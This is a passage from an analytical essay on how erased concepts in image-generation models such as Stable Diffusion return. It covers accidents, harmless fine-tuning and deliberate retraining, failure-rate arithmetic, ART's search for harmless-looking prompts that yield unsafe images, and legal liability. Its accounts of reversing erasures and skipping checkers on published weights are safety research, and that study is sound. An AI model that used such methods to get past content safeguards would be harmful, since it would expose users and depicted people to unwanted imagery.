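The average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread among users. If the 10,000 people who make 100 images each all face the same 0.03% risk, about 296 of them see erased content, nearly all only once. If all the risk instead falls on 100 people whose prompts fail 3% of the time, about 95 people see it, in about three pictures each. Both patterns produce about 300 images with erased content. The second is closer to what Komaei Koma and colleagues' seed test suggests, since failures there seemed to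 cluster around certain prompts. People who write about medicine or art history, for example, could therefore have most of the accidents.

Measuring such a low rate requires a very accurate detector or a lot of human checking. If a detector caught all 300 real failures but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images, it would flag about 1,300 images in total. Only 23% of those would show the erased content, so a developer who relied on the raw count would overestimate the rate more than fourfold.

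### The average rate and the worst case

Let $q(c)$ be the probability that prompt $c$ produces erased content, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of prompts that ordinary users write and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all prompts that anyone could write. Accidents depend on the average

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[q(c)]$$

while a person seeking the content is interested in the worst case

$$W = \max_{c \in \mathcal{A}} q(c)$$

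The average can never exceed the worst case, but it can be far below it. Two invented models show how the ranking can reverse.

| Model | Failure | Average rate | Worst case | Expected accidents in a million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One ordinary prompt in ten million always fails | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | Every prompt fails once in 1,000 images | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Model B looks much safer in a worst-case test but produces 10,000 times as many accidents. It also wouldn't stop a patient attacker, who would have a 95% chance of getting at least one image with the erased content after generating 3,000.

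*ART* shows how much the choice of prompts can change the share of images that a detector flags. Q16, one of its image detectors, flagged 12 of 1,240 images (1.0%) that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from ordinary photograph captions. It flagged 1,616 of 7,815 (20.7%) made from harmless-looking prompts that *ART* had found by searching for ones that lead to unsafe images. *ART* tested the generator without any erasure, so neither figure is an accident rate for an erased model. Photograph captions also differ from what people ask an image generator to draw. The search kept only prompts that several text detectors classified as safe, so the higher figure isn't a true worst case.

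For customisers, the average has to cover training runs as well as prompts. Suppose one customised model in ten loses its erasure and then shows the erased content in 5% of ordinary images. The average over all customised models is 0.5%, but the owner of an affected model will see the content in about one image in 20, and the other nine owners won't see it. A developer who tested only the unchanged model would miss the problem. Kim and colleagues' test of fine-tuned models with clean prompts is a better guide to this risk than any test on the released weights, although it covers only a few training runs.

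An average counts every picture equally, which is a serious limitation. Three hundred unexpected cars in a million images would be a nuisance, while 300 nude images in a children's drawing app would be a disaster. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that even rare resurgence is an unacceptable risk in many contexts. The average is still the right way to estimate how often accidents happen, but how many are acceptable depends on the content and who is likely to see it.

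### Do both risks need the same fix?

One objection to separating accidental reactivation from deliberate misuse is that they have the same cause. If the weights can still produce a concept, an attacker can search for a way to trigger it, and a benign user can trigger it by accident. Liu and Zhang's definition of incomplete removal doesn't mention intent. A model that could no longer draw the concept would protect against both risks.

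Some results support this view. Receler, which trains against hostile prompts, was also the best at blocking ordinary synonyms in Amara and colleagues' test. Meta-Unlearning gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning.

But protection against attacks doesn't reliably prevent accidents. AdvUnlearn also trains against hostile prompts, yet in the same test synonyms brought erased objects back about twice as often with AdvUnlearn as with Receler. The rate was also slightly higher than with MACE, which has no such training.

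Erasure with UCE can withstand harmless fine-tuning but fail when someone deliberately tries to reverse it. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, harmless fine-tuning hardly changed UCE's score for erased objects. When Liu and Zhang retrained a UCE model on pictures of erased objects, the objects came back in more than half of the images. The two tests used different objects and classifiers, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

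Hardening a model against attacks can also make it worse for ordinary users. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) argues that focusing only on adversarial robustness leads to over-erasure, in which the model also loses similar concepts and harmless ones that often appear with the erased one. It treats both over-erasure and erasure that comes undone as serious failures. Over-erasure damages legitimate pictures, while erasure that comes undone gives a false sense of safety. A developer who measures only resistance to attack won't see over-erasure, which mainly affects people who never wanted the erased content.

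Modular LoRA, image checkers and repeated erasure tests help against accidental reactivation, but they can't stop deliberate misuse of published weights, because a person seeking the content can skip them.

The case for a single fix is stronger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't remove a checker that the company applies to every finished picture. The same checker can then stop both accidental and deliberate output. The company still needs to test it on a random sample of normal pictures and have skilled testers try to get past it. A company that builds its service on someone else's weights also needs to know where those weights came from, because neither test is sure to expose sabotage.

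Accidental reactivation and deliberate misuse partly share a cause, but the available repairs don't protect equally against both. If someone invents a method that erases a concept completely and leaves everything else intact, the distinction will matter much less. Until then, developers have to decide which failures they are trying to prevent.

### How common are accidents in practice?

Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they studied accidental return using standard academic benchmarks and synthetic settings, and they call for research on how much it matters in real deployments. They expect longer chains of updates to be a particular concern because each update could add to the effect of the one before.

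Kim and colleagues come closest to naming a real incident. They warn that people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes could unknowingly make offensive content, with serious consequences. They cite a 2024 story in the South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun* with a headline about a photo app that turned ID photos into nude photos. Neither concept erasure nor fine-tuning appears in the headline, so this isn't a confirmed case of an erased concept returning. An app could produce such pictures even if nothing had ever been erased from its model.

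Some evidence comes from real prompts, though not from erased models. To build its training data, *ART* searched Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and images, for 81 keywords linked to harmful content and collected 1,000 prompts for each. It kept a prompt only if three text detectors found it harmless and at least one of three image detectors flagged its picture. This left 15,607 prompts, about 19% of the 81,000 collected if none appeared under two keywords.

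That shows that harmless wording and harmful pictures occur together outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that the combination is common, because *ART* searched for it using keywords chosen to find it. Nor does it show that the pictures were accidents, since some of the people who wrote those prompts may have wanted them.

It is also unclear how many people use erased models. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* describes erasure after training as the main way to keep image generators safe and compliant with copyright. That may be true of what researchers study, but it doesn't identify any commercial product that depends on erasure. According to *ART*, commercial generators in 2024 instead checked the prompt before drawing anything and the picture afterwards.

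A company could have erased concepts from its model without announcing it, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that commercial services avoid the technique. How much a high accident rate in laboratory tests matters to the public depends on how many people use erased models and whether the services running them have other safeguards. *ART* cites millions of downloads a month for the Stable Diffusion versions it tested, but download counts don't show how many people use those copies, what they ask for or whether anyone has erased anything from them.

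A lack of reported accidents would also be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a service has 300 accidents in a million images, and users report one in 1,000 accidents. The expected number of reports is 0.3, and the chance of receiving none is about 74%. Users who do complain will probably say the model drew something offensive, since they can't report a failed erasure unless they know there was one.

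To confirm a case of accidental reactivation, an investigator would need to know which concepts the developer had erased, how anyone had changed the model since, and the prompt and seed that produced the picture. Running the same prompt on the model from just after the erasure would show whether a later change was responsible. Usually nobody keeps these records for a model on someone's own computer.

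A company that hosts an erased model is in a much better position to measure accidental reactivation. It could draw a random sample of ordinary requests, have people review the pictures and publish the failure rate. If it has the original weights, it could also run the same requests on the model without the erasure to see how much the erasure helped.

### Who is responsible for an accident?

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a dilemma in which either the developer must erase harmful concepts permanently, or responsibility shifts to the downstream user who brings them back, even inadvertently. No tested method guarantees permanent erasure, so strictly requiring it would amount to banning the publication of models whose safety depends on erasure. Making users responsible is also a problem, because someone customising a model may not know which concepts the developer erased and can't easily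 look for a fault that nobody has described.

It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it can reasonably control. Developers know that people will fine-tune a published model, so they can test the erasure under typical fine-tuning and publish the results, including the failures. Customisers can repeat that test before they share a new version. A company that sells fine-tuning can do all of this and its customers can't, which is a good reason to place most of the responsibility on the company. Ordinary users who haven't changed the model have the least control.

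The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, under which Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, makes users accountable for the output they generate and its later uses, with no exception for unintended output. It also provides the model without a warranty and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same use restrictions. Several of those restrictions depend on purpose, such as the one against using the model to exploit or harm minors. An accident might not breach them, but the user would still be accountable for the image. The licence binds only the people who accept it, so it can't remove the rights of someone whose face appears in the image.

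The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Almost no customiser would reach that threshold. Stability AI's retraining for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, so a third would be 50,000. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth run took 245 seconds on one graphics card. If GPU time is a fair measure of computing power, someone could repeat that run more than 700,000 times before reaching a third. Older models such as Stable Diffusion may also be too small for the guidelines to treat as general-purpose.

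Most erasure methods take minutes or hours, so a company that erases nudity from another developer's model would normally not become its provider. Neither would a hobbyist who accidentally undoes the erasure. The threshold is based on how much computing a change needs, regardless of its effect, so it could exclude a short training run that restores nudity and include a long one that has no effect on safety. The guidelines also concern a provider's duties under the Act and don't determine who is liable for a particular picture.

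The reason for an erasure can matter too. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite, as one reason for unlearning, the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which is about deleting personal data, not how often a face appears in a model's output. If someone's likeness returned after harmless fine-tuning, that person could ask whether the developer had ever deleted the data, whatever the customiser intended.

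Intent matters more in some areas of law than in others. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish intentional conduct, including producing and possessing abuse material. A person who receives such an image by accident hasn't intentionally produced it, but keeping it after seeing what it shows could become intentional possession. In US copyright law, an innocent mistake doesn't excuse infringement, although a court can reduce the damages. A firm could therefore face legal trouble over an advertisement that includes Iron Man, even if it never requested the character.

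New EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material will apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". For accidental reactivation, a great deal depends on what triggers a ban:

| If the ban depends on | Developer of an erased model | Customiser who undoes the erasure by accident |
|---|---|---|
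| The purpose of the system or its user | Probably not liable, since the erasure was meant to prevent the content | Probably not liable |
| A lack of reasonable safeguards | Liable if the erasure was the only safeguard and was known to be fragile | Possibly liable for sharing the model without a new test |
| The output itself | Could be liable for a single image | Could be liable for a single image |

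The AI Act doesn't always require intent. Its existing ban on manipulative systems covers those with either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. If regulators judge a model with erased content by its safeguards, published evidence that erasures fail after ordinary fine-tuning will make it harder for a developer to call such a failure unforeseeable.
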